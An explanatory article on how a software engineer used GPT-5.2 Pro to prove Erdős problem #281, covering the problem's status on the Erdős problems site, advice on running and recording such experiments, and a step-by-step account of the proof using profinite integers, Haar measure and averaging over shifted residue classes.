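# How Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem #281

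## The problem, the website and the model

Erdős problem #281 is a yes-or-no question in number theory about how much of the integers an infinite family of arithmetic progressions must cover. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham posed it in 1980. In January 2026, Neel Somani, a software engineer and startup founder, gave the question to GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, and the model returned a correct proof that the answer is yes. At the time, the main online catalogue of Erdős's questions listed #281 as open. Shortly afterwards, a reader of the catalogue noticed that the answer already followed from two older theorems combined.

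### Somani and GPT-5.2 Pro

Somani studied computer science, mathematics and business at the University of California, Berkeley. He then worked as a software engineer at Airbnb and as a quantitative researcher at the investment firm Citadel, according to the Founder Reports interview *From Airbnb Engineer to Blockchain Founder*. In 2022 he founded Eclipse, which builds blockchain infrastructure and has raised about $65 million in venture capital. By the time of the interview, he was spending most of his working hours on research and writing about AI. His interests included formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as it should.

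Somani had been trying language models on unsolved math problems before he tried #281. He told TechCrunch in January 2026 that he wanted "to establish a baseline" for which open problems the models could solve and where they struggled. Slashdot reprinted the remark in *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*.

The model he used was about a month old. At its launch, Fast Company Middle East described three variants of GPT-5.2: Instant for everyday questions, Thinking for harder professional tasks, and Pro, which takes longer to answer and which OpenAI recommended for accuracy in complex domains. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (11 December 2025) called Pro and Thinking the company's strongest models yet for science and mathematics. Pro scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. On FrontierMath,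 a test of expert-level mathematics, OpenAI gave a figure only for Thinking, which solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers.

Neither test requires solving an open problem, so a case study in the same announcement is a better guide to what Somani could expect. Researchers asked GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an open question in statistical learning theory, about whether more data always reduces the average error of a certain estimate. They gave it no outline or intermediate steps. The model produced a proof, which the researchers and outside specialists then checked. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it describes one success without giving the number of other questions the researchers had tried. GPT-5.2 Pro was soon superseded. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 an amateur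 mathematician was putting Erdős problems to a successor, GPT-5.4 Pro.

### What "open" means on the Erdős problems site

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered questions through many of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, so in early 2023 he began a list for his own use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he put a couple of hundred problems online, more or less expecting nobody else to look at them. In August 2025 he added a comment thread to each problem, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around the threads. By early 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them as solved, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind. On 17 October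 2026 it listed 1,221 problems, with 576 resolved, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

On Erdős Problems, "open" means that Bloom, who maintains the site, knows of no published solution. Under each open problem he prints a disclaimer that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website", and that there may be literature he does not know of which solves the problem in part or in full. In his answers to common questions, he also tells readers not to assume that a problem listed as unsolved is in fact unsolved. Nor does the label mean that anybody has tried hard to find a solution, and for many entries probably nobody has.

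There is good evidence that many Erdős problems listed as "open" have already been solved. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its earlier GPT-5 model had found published solutions to ten of them. Feng and colleagues ran an AI system over the 700 problems listed as open in December 2025. It answered 13 meaningfully, and nine of those already had a solution in the literature. That ratio is weak evidence about the other 687, because problems that yield to a quick attack are the ones that somebody may have already solved in passing. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to #333 that he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős himself had resolved the question in a 1977 paper.

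Labelling a problem solved or open takes judgement even when the literature is known. Bloom wrote on the Lean community's online chat in February 2026 that whether a problem counts as solved is partly "a matter of taste", for example when somebody has proved a statement for all large integers and only a finite computation remains. He also rewords some of Erdős's questions where he finds the original hard to follow, so the wording on the site may differ from the printed version.

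Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a companion page, the AI contributions wiki, to track what AI systems had done with these problems. Section 1 lists AI results on problems that were open beforehand, and Section 2 lists AI solutions for which someone later found an earlier human solution. Both sections can contain correct and original proofs, and an entry can move from Section 1 to Section 2 without any change to its proof. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, noted in January 2026 that the proof of #281 had made that move.

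The wiki's sorting does not measure difficulty either. Tao writes there that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, from a core of extremely hard ones to a "long tail" of questions that few people have explored. He adds that it is hard to tell which kind a problem is without an expert review of the literature.

### The question that Erdős and Graham asked

Problem #281 comes from Erdős and Graham's *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory* (1980), a book-length survey of open questions with a chapter on what they called covering congruences. Stating the problem requires a few definitions, all of which can be illustrated with small numbers.

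For a positive integer n, called the modulus, the congruence class a (mod n) is the set of all integers that leave the same remainder as a when divided by n. The class 1 (mod 3), for instance, contains 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on, as well as −2, −5 and so on. The density of a set is the share of the integers from 1 to N that belong to it, in the limit as N grows. A class with modulus n contains one integer in every n, so its density is 1/n. An infinite set can have density 0. The square numbers, for example, make up 10 of the first 100 positive integers but only 100 of the first 10,000, and their share keeps shrinking toward 0.

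Given a list of different moduli, a residue choice is a selection of one congruence class for each modulus. The integers in none of the chosen classes form its uncovered set. With the moduli 2 and 4, one residue choice is 0 (mod 2) and 0 (mod 4). The multiples of 4 are already in 0 (mod 2), so the uncovered set consists of the odd numbers and has density 1/2. Another residue choice is 0 (mod 2) and 1 (mod 4). These classes do not overlap, and the uncovered set consists of the integers in 3 (mod 4), such as 3, 7 and 11, and has density 1/4.

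A good choice can cover everything. Filaseta, Ford and colleagues (2007), in *Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences*, open with the example

0 (mod 2), 0 (mod 3), 1 (mod 4), 1 (mod 6), 11 (mod 12),

and every integer belongs to at least one of these five classes. If one keeps the same five moduli and chooses the class of 0 each time, the integers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 are left over, and they have density 1/3. So a fixed list of moduli can leave anything from nothing to a third of the integers, depending on the residues. Erdős was fond of such systems. In 1950 he asked whether a finite system with distinct moduli can cover all the integers when its smallest modulus is as large as one likes, and he later wrote that this was perhaps his favourite problem.

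Problem #281 concerns an infinite sequence of moduli n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …. A residue choice a picks one class for each modulus, a₁ (mod n₁), a₂ (mod n₂) and so on, and U(a) is its uncovered set. The integers that avoid the first k classes form a larger set, whose density is the first-k density dₖ(a). This density always exists, because the pattern that finitely many classes make repeats with a period equal to the least common multiple of their moduli. But the mathematician Abram Besicovitch showed in 1934 that U(a) itself can have no density, even when every chosen class is the class of 0, according to the entry for a neighbouring question on Erdős Problems.

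Erdős and Graham start from a sequence of moduli so rich that no residue choice can leave much behind: for every a, the set U(a) has density 0. They ask whether finitely many of the moduli already do nearly all of the work. Given a tolerance ε, such as one in a thousand, is there one k for which the first k classes leave a density below ε, no matter which residues one picks? In symbols, the question is whether

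for every a: U(a) has density 0

implies

for every ε > 0 there is a k such that for every a: dₖ(a) < ε.

The converse is easy to prove. If such a k exists for every ε, then for any residue choice a, the integers that avoid all the classes also avoid the first k, so U(a) lies inside a set of density less than ε. Since this holds for every ε, U(a) has density 0. Erdős and Graham were in effect asking whether two ways of saying that a sequence of moduli covers almost all integers are equivalent.

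### The easy case of coprime moduli

One can settle the question in a few lines when the moduli are pairwise coprime, meaning that no two share a factor greater than 1. The moduli 2, 3, 5 and 7 are an example. By the Chinese remainder theorem, each combination of remainders on division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 occurs exactly once in any run of 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 consecutive integers. A residue choice forbids one remainder for each modulus, which leaves 1 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 combinations. The remaining integers therefore have density 48/210, or 8/35, whichever remainders are forbidden.

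In general, as Filaseta and colleagues note, pairwise coprime moduli give

dₖ(a) = (1 − 1/n₁)(1 − 1/n₂) … (1 − 1/nₖ)

for all a alike. If this product shrinks to 0 as k grows, then a k that works for one residue choice works for all of them. The primes are an example. After 2, 3, 5 and 7 the product is about 0.229, the prime 11 brings it to about 0.208, and 13 to about 0.192. For a tolerance of one fifth, then, k = 6 is enough whatever residues one picks.

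Suppose instead that the product levels off at some positive number c. This happens only when the reciprocals 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … have a finite sum. If we choose the class of 0 for every modulus, the moduli after the k-th together remove at most a share 1/nₖ₊₁ + 1/nₖ₊₂ + … of the integers up to N, because at most N/nᵢ of those integers are multiples of nᵢ. This tail is tiny once k is large, so the uncovered set has density c, and the sequence fails the condition that Erdős and Graham imposed. So for coprime moduli the answer to #281 is yes.

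### Where the difficulty lies

This argument fails at its first step when the moduli have common factors, because dₖ(a) then depends on a. That leaves two gaps between what one may assume and what one has to prove, and a careless proof can miss either.

One of them concerns the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". If the first-k densities tend to 0 for each residue choice a, then each a has its own k at which dₖ(a) drops below ε. But the problem requires a single k that works for every a. There are infinitely many residue choices, and a sequence of them might need ever larger values of k, in which case no single k would work.

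The other gap concerns limits, and it arises even for a single residue choice. U(a) can have density 0 even though dₖ(a) does not tend to 0 as k grows. For example, take the classes 1 (mod 10), 2 (mod 100), 3 (mod 1,000) and so on. Every positive integer i lies in the i-th class, so no positive integer is left uncovered and U(a) has density 0. But the first k classes together have density less than 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9, so dₖ(a) always stays above 8/9. This happens because the later classes have very low density, yet each contains a positive integer much smaller than its modulus. The class 0 (mod n) contains no positive integer smaller than n, which is why the tail estimate in the coprime case was safe.

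The powers of 10 are not a counterexample to #281, because they do not satisfy its hypothesis. Choosing the class of 0 for each of them leaves every integer that is not a multiple of 10 uncovered, a set of density 9/10. But the example does rule out the obvious argument. Even if some residue choice a keeps its first-k densities above ε for every k, U(a) need not have positive density, so there is no immediate contradiction. A proof has to use a to construct another residue choice that leaves too much uncovered. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof does this by shifting the chosen classes at random.

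In a comment quoted on Hacker News, Tao named errors in interchanging limits or quantifiers as "the main pitfall to avoid here". The same discussion includes a proof with an error of this kind. One commenter gave the prompt to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and reported that it had also solved the problem, and much faster. DeepSeek's proof handles the quantifiers correctly: from the assumption that no single k works, it obtains one residue choice whose first-k densities never fall below ε. The error is in the next step, which takes the uncovered set of this choice to have a density equal to the limit of the first-k densities. The powers of 10 are a counterexample to that step. The commenter had used a third model, Claude Opus, to compare both proofs, and it rated them equivalent.

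## Choosing the problem and asking the model

Over the weekend of 10–11 January 2026, a week before his success with #281, Somani gave GPT-5.2 Pro a different Erdős problem, #397, and the model solved that one too. Press coverage of the two problems overlapped, so readers can easily attribute the run time or the checks for one to the other.

### The earlier test on problem #397

Problem #397 is about central binomial coefficients, the numbers 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on. Write C(n) for the n-th of them, which counts the ways to choose n objects out of 2n. The problem asks whether the equation

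C(m₁) C(m₂) … = C(n₁) C(n₂) …

has only finitely many solutions in which the numbers m₁, m₂, …, n₁, n₂, … are all different. The answer is no. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, a page in a library of formally stated conjectures, credits Somani and ChatGPT with an infinite family of solutions. For every whole number a ≥ 2, if c = 8a² + 8a + 1, then

C(a) C(2a + 2) C(c) = C(a + 1) C(2a) C(c + 1).

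Anyone with school algebra can check this. Neighbouring central binomial coefficients have a simple ratio, C(n + 1)/C(n) = 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1). If one collects the terms of the equation into such ratios and cancels, what remains is

(16a² + 16a + 3)/(8a² + 8a + 2) = (2c + 1)/(c + 1),

and the formula for c makes the two numerators equal and the two denominators equal. With a = 2, for example, c is 49 and the identity reads 6 × 924 × C(49) = 20 × 70 × C(50). The case a = 1 does not count, because a + 1 and 2a are then both 2, and the problem requires different numbers.

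Harvey (2026), in *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, reported on 12 January that GPT-5.2 Pro had generated the proof and that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had formalised it. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Tao then accepted the result.

Like #281, problem #397 turned out to have earlier work on it. Somebody had already asked the question on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and the mathematician Elkies had replied with a different construction that produces solutions. By 14 January the Erdős problems site mentioned this exchange. A full answer requires infinitely many solutions. Bloom believed that Elkies's argument can give them, which would make it an earlier answer to #397, but nobody had confirmed this by that date.

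The 15-minute figure in some accounts of Somani's work refers to #397. It appears in the headline of Dataconomy's *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes*, published on 19 January, after Somani had announced #281. The Aristotle check described above was also for #397. Tao first judged the #281 proof by reading it.

### The run on problem #281

*GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, a web article, gives 17 January 2026 as the date Somani submitted #281 to the model. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* links to his announcement on X. The timestamp encoded in the post's number shows that it went up at 01:17 UTC on 18 January, when it was still 17 January in the United States. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted about the result on 18 January.

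Somani probably ran the model a day before the announcement. He shared the conversation through a public link, and the addresses of such links appear to begin with a time stamp, which in this case decodes to 23:06 UTC on 16 January.

According to Hacker News users who opened the shared chat, Somani sent a single prompt, the model reasoned for 41 minutes, and its first reply contained the complete proof. A chat log does not show what happened before or after the chat, so it is not enough to determine how autonomously the model worked.

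The exact wording of the prompt is uncertain. One reader of the chat wrote that Somani appeared to have pasted in the problem verbatim. Another participant in the same discussion tried the problem on Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot. The shared conversation, *Residue Class Density Problem*, opens with the statement from the Erdős problems site, word for word and with no added instructions. This offers some indirect support, since the participant may have been copying Somani's prompt, but they could just as easily have taken the text from the site. The commenter who tried DeepSeek claimed to have used "the same prompt" but did not quote it.

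It is also unclear whether the model could search the web during those 41 minutes. One commenter expected that it would have searched, because ChatGPT's progress messages usually show it doing so on such tasks, but the commenter was describing ChatGPT in general rather than this run.

It is also unknown why Somani picked #281 or how many other problems he tried that week. His stated aim of establishing a baseline explains why he was testing the model on open problems, but hundreds of other entries on the site would have fit that aim equally well.

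### Which problem to choose

Another amateur did explain his choice of problem. Grayzel, now a master's student in computer science at Dartmouth College, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to find the first complete solution to problem #659. According to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026), he wanted a problem that he could understand, that seemed likely to have an easily verifiable solution, and that others had not worked on much.

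Tao's comments on the AI contributions wiki support the last of these criteria. He writes that a problem Erdős stated only once, with little record of follow-up work, may be one of the under-explored ones that suit current AI tools. Problem #281 seemed to fit this description. On 14 January, its page had three sentences of notes, which covered little beyond the easy converse and the coprime case. The model was also more likely to solve a neglected problem than a famous one. Harvey reported that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on competition-level mathematics but only 25% on open-ended research questions, and that Tao described the Erdős problems it had solved as "lowest-hanging fruit" that standard techniques could reach.

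Choosing a neglected problem raises the chance of a correct proof, but also the chance that the answer is already in print, because nobody has searched the literature thoroughly. Within days, both of Somani's problems turned out to have answers already in print. Someone who wants a new theorem should search under several phrasings before running the model, and should still expect to miss things.

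A clear statement matters because a model may answer the question as written when Erdős meant something else. For example, #280, the entry just before Somani's, also starts from a sequence of moduli with one class chosen for each. The question is whether a substantial number of the integers below the k-th modulus must lie outside the first k classes. The mathematician Stijn Cambie noticed that the moduli 2, 4, 8, 16, … give a trivial counterexample. If one chooses the classes 0 (mod 2), 3 (mod 4), 5 (mod 8), 9 (mod 16) and so on, then 1 is the only positive integer below the k-th modulus that lies outside the first k classes. A model could find the same counterexample and answer the printed question without settling what a more interesting version would be.

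By comparison, the wording of #281 is robust. It does not require the moduli to be larger than 1, which comes up as a concern in Kimi's reasoning, but the omission is harmless because the only class with modulus 1 is the set of all integers. If 1 is one of the moduli, every integer is covered and the answer is trivially yes.

Of Grayzel's criteria, easy verification is the one an amateur is most likely to underrate. An answer to #397 is a formula, which a reader can test on a pocket calculator before working through the algebra. Answering yes to #281 requires an argument about infinitely many residue choices, with no number to test, and the commenter who posted DeepSeek's version did not see the error in it. Someone without the training to check such an argument needs either an expert willing to read it or a formalisation in Lean. Even with Lean, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement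 matches the original question.

The problems still open are also harder on average than those Somani could choose from, because by 2026 people had run language models over much of the list. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI and the site's maintainer, counted 652 open problems in August 2026. Bloom selected 68 of these for their interest and difficulty, and the benchmark gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. One of the systems, GPT-6 Astra, solved two, or 3%. This probably understates the chances on a typical open problem, since Bloom deliberately chose hard ones and the systems had to write their proofs in Lean.

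### Whether to allow web search

With search on, the model may find that somebody has already answered the question. It can also look up the exact statement of a theorem it uses, where it might otherwise get a condition wrong. But if it then produces a proof, it is harder to tell whether it worked out the argument itself or adapted one it found. It may also stop trying to solve a problem because it finds a source that describes the problem as open.

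The prompt published with a later solution, to problem #1196, included an instruction not to search the internet and presented the task as a test of original proof-writing. In the discussion under pr337h4m's *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, one reader called that instruction the key to the success, and another replied that the model had been trained on the internet anyway.

Turning search off prevents the model from copying a proof it finds online during the run, but it may still have seen one in training. Leaving search on does not guarantee that the model will find an earlier solution. For #281, one of the two older theorems was apparently not available online. It is probably most informative to run the model without search, then look for earlier solutions in a fresh conversation with search on. Switching the tool off is more reliable than telling the model not to search,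 because the model may not follow the instruction.

### One prompt or many

A single prompt is easy to interpret because, if it contains only the problem, no hint from the user can have entered the proof. Other people can also give the same text to other models and compare the results, which would be much harder if the user had been steering. In the Kimi conversation, for instance, the model's early reasoning includes the question of whether any moduli whose reciprocals have an infinite sum must leave density 0 uncovered. They need not, because the reciprocals of the even numbers 2, 4, 6, … have an infinite sum, yet choosing the class of 0 for each of these moduli leaves all the odd numbers uncovered.

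One run is a small sample, since the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with an identical prompt. Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026) used an internal OpenAI model to solve several problems. After verifying each solution, they gave the same problem to ChatGPT-5.4 Pro five independent times and linked to the attempts that succeeded. This gives a rough idea of how reliably a publicly available model can solve these problems. Nobody appears to have published similar repeats of Somani's prompt with GPT-5.2 Pro, so its success rate on #281 could be anywhere from modest to nearly certain.

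Running a prompt repeatedly also creates more work, because somebody has to check every answer. A person who runs a prompt twenty times and reports only the most convincing reply may be reporting the error that is hardest to spot.

Unlike independent repeats, follow-up prompts within one conversation let the user point out a gap and ask for a repair. Some problems seem to need them. Liam Price wrote on the Erdős problems site that problem #851 had taken more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning. But the user may start to contribute part of the mathematics by raising objections. If the user cannot follow the proof, on the other hand, repeated requests to fix it may only make the text more persuasive.

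### What record to keep

Because Somani shared a public link to the chat, other people can check how long the model reasoned and how many prompts he sent without relying on his memory. But a shared chat is an incomplete record of the experiment. It shows one conversation that its owner selected and leaves out any earlier attempts on the same problem or failures on others.

A person repeating the test should therefore write down, before seeing any answer, which problems they intend to try and how many times. For each attempt, including failures, it helps to record the full prompt, the date, the web search setting and the model's name. The name may be hard to confirm. In pr337h4m's thread, one reader asked whether ChatGPT's web interface shows which model is answering. When an identical prompt produced an answer with no visible reasoning time, another reader suspected that the service had silently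 switched models.

It also helps to save a copy of the problem's page as it stood before the run. Bloom updates entries quickly once somebody posts a solution, and the current page then no longer shows what the site said when the user chose the problem. The saved copy should have a note of which literature searches came before the run and which came after, since the value of "no prior solution found" depends on the search behind it.

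## The proof the model wrote

DeepSeek's short proof of problem #281 is tempting but wrong, and GPT-5.2 Pro's proof is easiest to understand as a repair of it. One reader who did not know the area found DeepSeek's four short paragraphs fairly comprehensible but could not follow GPT-5.2 Pro's proof at all. DeepSeek's proof is easier to follow partly because it skips the hardest step.

### The tempting argument

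DeepSeek argued by contradiction. Suppose that for some tolerance ε no single k works. Then for every k there is a residue choice that is bad for k, meaning that its first k classes leave a density of at least ε uncovered. A choice that is bad for k is also bad for every smaller number, because fewer classes leave at least as much uncovered. But a choice that is bad for k = 10 may have nothing in common with one that is bad for k = 1,000.

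DeepSeek first found a single residue choice that is bad for every k. It cited a general theorem about compact spaces, but one can also build the choice by hand. The modulus n₁ has only n₁ classes, and each k has a bad choice, so at least one class must come first in bad choices for infinitely many k. One then fixes that class and picks a class for n₂ in the same way, looking only at bad choices that begin with the fixed class, and continues with n₃, n₄ and so on. The resulting residue choice a has dₖ(a) ≥ ε for every k. This half of the argument is correct, and GPT-5.2 Pro's proof ends with a version of it.

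DeepSeek then made the error of taking the density of U(a) to be the limit of the first-k densities. In the powers-of-10 counterexample to this step, the classes covered the positive integers but left 0 and many negative integers uncovered. This might suggest that the problem comes from counting in only one direction.

The powers of 3 rule that out. List all the integers as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, and for the modulus 3ⁱ choose the class of the i-th integer in the list:

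0 (mod 3), 1 (mod 9), −1 (mod 27), 2 (mod 81), −2 (mod 243), …

Every integer lies in the class chosen for it, so U(a) is empty. But the densities of the classes add up to 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, so the integers left by the first k classes always have a density of at least 1/2 (2/3, 5/9, 14/27 and 41/81 for the first four values of k). By DeepSeek's reasoning, the empty set would also have a density of at least 1/2.

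A reader who doubted the same step offered another counterexample. For each positive integer n, remove every integer that leaves a remainder less than 2ⁿ when divided by 6ⁿ. Each removal takes out 1/3ⁿ of the integers, so more than half survive any finite number of removals. But every positive integer m is removed once 2ⁿ exceeds m. This refutes the general claim about shrinking periodic sets on which DeepSeek relied, although the construction is not a residue choice, because it removes 2ⁿ classes for the modulus 6ⁿ.

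The powers of 3, like the powers of 10, do not contradict the theorem, because choosing the class of 0 for every modulus leaves a set of density 2/3 uncovered.

### A space with a uniform random choice

DeepSeek's step would be valid if density behaved like probability. If no two events in an infinite sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians call this countable additivity, and density does not have it. Each integer has density 0, but the set of all integers has density 1. For the same reason, nobody can pick an integer uniformly at random. The probabilities would have to add up to 1, but their sum would be infinite if every integer had the same positive probability and 0 if every integer had probability 0.

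GPT-5.2 Pro moved the problem to the profinite integers, a larger space in which a uniform random choice does exist. A profinite integer is a list of remainders, one for each modulus, that are consistent with one another. For example, if the remainder for 12 is 7, then the remainder for 4 must be 3 and the remainder for 6 must be 1. Every ordinary integer gives such a list, but some lists come from no ordinary integer. One has remainder 0 for every power of 2 and remainder 1 for every odd modulus above 1, and the Chinese remainder theorem determines its remainders for all other moduli. The only ordinary integer divisible by every power of 2 is 0, but 0 leaves remainder 0, not 1, when divided by 3.

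One can pick a profinite integer at random by choosing its remainder modulo each factorial in turn, starting with a fair coin toss for the remainder modulo 2. Three of the six remainders modulo 6 agree with the result, and one picks among them with equal probability. One then repeats this step for 24, 120 and the later factorials. Every modulus divides some factorial, so these choices determine all the remainders. The resulting probability distribution is the Haar measure, written μ. The set of profinite integers with remainder a modulo n has measure 1/n, which is also the density of the class a (mod n).

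One can add two profinite integers by adding their remainders for each modulus. Adding a fixed t to every point moves the class of a modulo n to the class of a + t. Both classes have measure 1/n, so the shift does not change the measure of any set. Moreira (2021) states this in *Ergodic Ramsey Theory* for compact groups in general, including the profinite integers and the points of a circle under rotation.

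Now fix a residue choice a, and let Vₖ(a) be the set of profinite integers that avoid its first k classes. Whether a point belongs to Vₖ(a) depends only on its remainder for one modulus, the least common multiple L of n₁, …, nₖ. If r of the L possible remainders avoid all k classes, then the ordinary integers that avoid them have density r/L, and Vₖ(a) has measure r/L too. So

μ(Vₖ(a)) = dₖ(a).

For instance, if the classes are 0 (mod 2) and 1 (mod 4), only the integers congruent to 3 (mod 4) remain, and both sides equal 1/4.

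As k grows, the sets Vₖ(a) shrink. Let V(a) be the set of profinite integers that avoid every class in the residue choice. Since μ is countably additive, one can add up what each new class removes and get the measure of everything removed. It follows that

μ(V(a)) = the limit of dₖ(a) as k grows.

This is the statement that DeepSeek needed, and it holds for the profinite integers but not for the ordinary ones. In the powers-of-3 example, the classes cover every ordinary integer, but V(a) still has measure at least 1/2. This is possible because the ordinary integers are countable and each has measure 0 in the profinite integers, so together they also have measure 0.

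The density of a set does not always equal the Haar measure of its closure, which is the set together with all the points it approaches. For example, the numbers n! + n (2, 4, 9, 28, 125, ...) have density 0, but their closure has measure 1. For any modulus m, n! + n leaves the same remainder as n once n is at least m, so the sequence has terms in every congruence class and its closure is the whole space. Demangos and Longhi (2024) study when density and measure agree in *Densities on Dedekind domains, completions and Haar measure*. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof avoids this difficulty because it equates the two only for the sets Vₖ(a), each of which depends on a single modulus.

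### Shifting the chosen classes

Erdős and Graham's condition concerns ordinary integers, so the proof has to get back to them from V(a). Take any profinite integer x and consider the points x + 1, x + 2, x + 3 and so on. The point x + m avoids the class aᵢ (mod nᵢ) exactly when m avoids the class aᵢ − x (mod nᵢ), where x stands for its own remainder for nᵢ. Write a − x for the residue choice in which every class has moved back by x in this way. Then

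x + m lies in V(a) exactly when m lies in U(a − x).

Every x therefore produces a new residue choice for the same moduli, and by assumption its uncovered set has density 0.

If x is an ordinary integer, the new choice does not help. For example, moving every class back by 5 moves the uncovered set back by 5 without changing its density. In the powers-of-3 example the uncovered set is empty, and it stays empty after any such shift. Other profinite integers can change the density, because their remainders for different moduli need not come from one ordinary integer.

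One useful shift for the powers of 3 is easy to write down. The numbers 2, 5, 14, 41 and 122 leave remainder 1 when one doubles them and divides by 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 respectively. The pattern continues, so there is a profinite integer x that acts like one half for every power of 3. Moving the classes back by this x turns them into

1 (mod 3), 5 (mod 9), 12 (mod 27), 42 (mod 81), 119 (mod 243), …

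The shift moves the classes but leaves the first-k densities unchanged, since it does not change Haar measure. Each of the original classes contained an integer very close to 0 compared with its modulus. In the new classes, the members nearest to 0 are 1, −4, 12, −39, 119 and so on, each roughly half its class's modulus in absolute value. A class with a modulus much larger than N therefore contains none of the integers from 1 to N, and the late classes with smaller moduli remove only a tiny share of them. So the uncovered set, which includes 2, 3, 6 and 8, has the density that the first-k densities approach, just over 1/2, whereas the original residue choice left no integers uncovered.

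### Averaging over every shift

For an arbitrary sequence of moduli, there may be no convenient formula for a good shift, so the proof averages over all shifts to show that a good one exists. The version below uses an inequality called Fatou's lemma where the model's original text used a stronger theorem.

Suppose that V(a) has positive measure δ. Pick x at random according to Haar measure, and let s(x, N) be the share of the integers from 1 to N that lie in U(a − x). For any fixed m, the point x + m is just as random as x, so it lies in V(a) with probability δ. The average of s(x, N) over all x is therefore δ for every N. For example, with only the classes 0 (mod 2) and 1 (mod 4), there are four different shifts, and each integer is uncovered in exactly one of the four.

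So for every N there is at least one x with s(x, N) ≥ δ, but x may change with N. Erdős and Graham's condition only requires the share to tend to 0 for each fixed x. Contradicting it therefore takes a single x for which the share does not tend to 0.

For this x the proof uses the upper density of U(a − x), which is the largest value that s(x, N) keeps approaching as N grows. By the reverse Fatou inequality,

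the average over x of the upper density of U(a − x) ≥ δ.

To prove the inequality, let g(x, M) be the least upper bound of s(x, N) over all N ≥ M. Since g(x, M) is at least s(x, M), its average over x is at least δ. As M grows, g(x, M) decreases to the upper density of U(a − x). Because Haar measure is countably additive and the values of g lie between 0 and 1, the averages converge to the average of the limit, which is therefore also at least δ.

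If the average over all shifts is at least δ, then for some shift x, the residue choice a − x leaves an uncovered set with upper density at least δ. But by assumption every uncovered set has density 0, so δ cannot be positive, and dₖ(a) tends to 0 for every residue choice a.

DeepSeek's argument lacked this step. It went from a residue choice a with dₖ(a) ≥ ε for every k directly to the conclusion that a itself leaves too much uncovered, which can be false, as the powers of 3 show. The bound does imply that V(a) has measure at least ε, so some shifted choice a − x leaves too much uncovered. This violates Erdős and Graham's condition, which must hold for every residue choice.

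### Fatou, Birkhoff or a maximal inequality

Accounts of the proof mention three tools for the averaging step because the step exists in three versions. According to *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, the model's proof used Birkhoff's pointwise ergodic theorem. Tao replaced this with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality when he rewrote the argument to check it. Later, another researcher ran GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly on the finished proof to look for errors. The model flagged a gap in the second step and suggested Fatou's lemma as a way around it.

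Birkhoff's theorem belongs to ergodic theory, which studies the long-run effects of repeating a step that preserves measure. Here the step is adding 1. In the form that Moreira gives for ergodic systems, the share of the points x + 1, x + 2, x + 3, … that land in a given set tends to the measure of that set for almost every starting point x. A system is ergodic if the step does not map any set of measure strictly between 0 and 1 to itself, so the space does not split into two parts of positive measure with no movement between them.

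Adding 1 in the profinite integers meets this condition. If this step maps a set E to itself, then for any modulus n it carries the part of E with remainder 0 onto the part with remainder 1, that part onto the part with remainder 2, and so on, so all n parts have the same measure. Whether a random point is in E is therefore independent of its remainder modulo n. The remainders for all n together determine the point, so membership in E must be independent of itself. If E has measure p, this means that p = p × p, so p is 0 or 1.

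Birkhoff's theorem, applied to V(a), gives more than the proof needs. For almost every x, the set U(a − x) has a density equal to the measure of V(a). Fatou's inequality gives only an upper density, and only for some x, but this is enough for the contradiction and does not require the system to be ergodic. "Almost every" allows a set of exceptions of measure 0. In the powers-of-3 example, the ordinary integers are among the exceptions, because shifting by one of them leaves nothing uncovered, while almost all shifts leave just over half of the integers uncovered.

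The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality limits how much the later classes can remove. Suppose again that V(a) has measure δ > 0, and choose k so large that dₖ(a) exceeds δ by only a tiny amount η. In the profinite integers, the classes after the k-th remove only a further share η. From some starting points x, they may still remove a much larger share of the integers up to N, as they do from 0 in the powers-of-3 example. Call x unlucky if the later classes remove more than δ/2 of the integers up to N for at least one N. By the maximal inequality, the set of unlucky points has measure at most a fixed multiple of η/δ. For small enough η, some points are not unlucky, and for each of these the uncovered share of the integers up to N is at least about δ/2 for large N.

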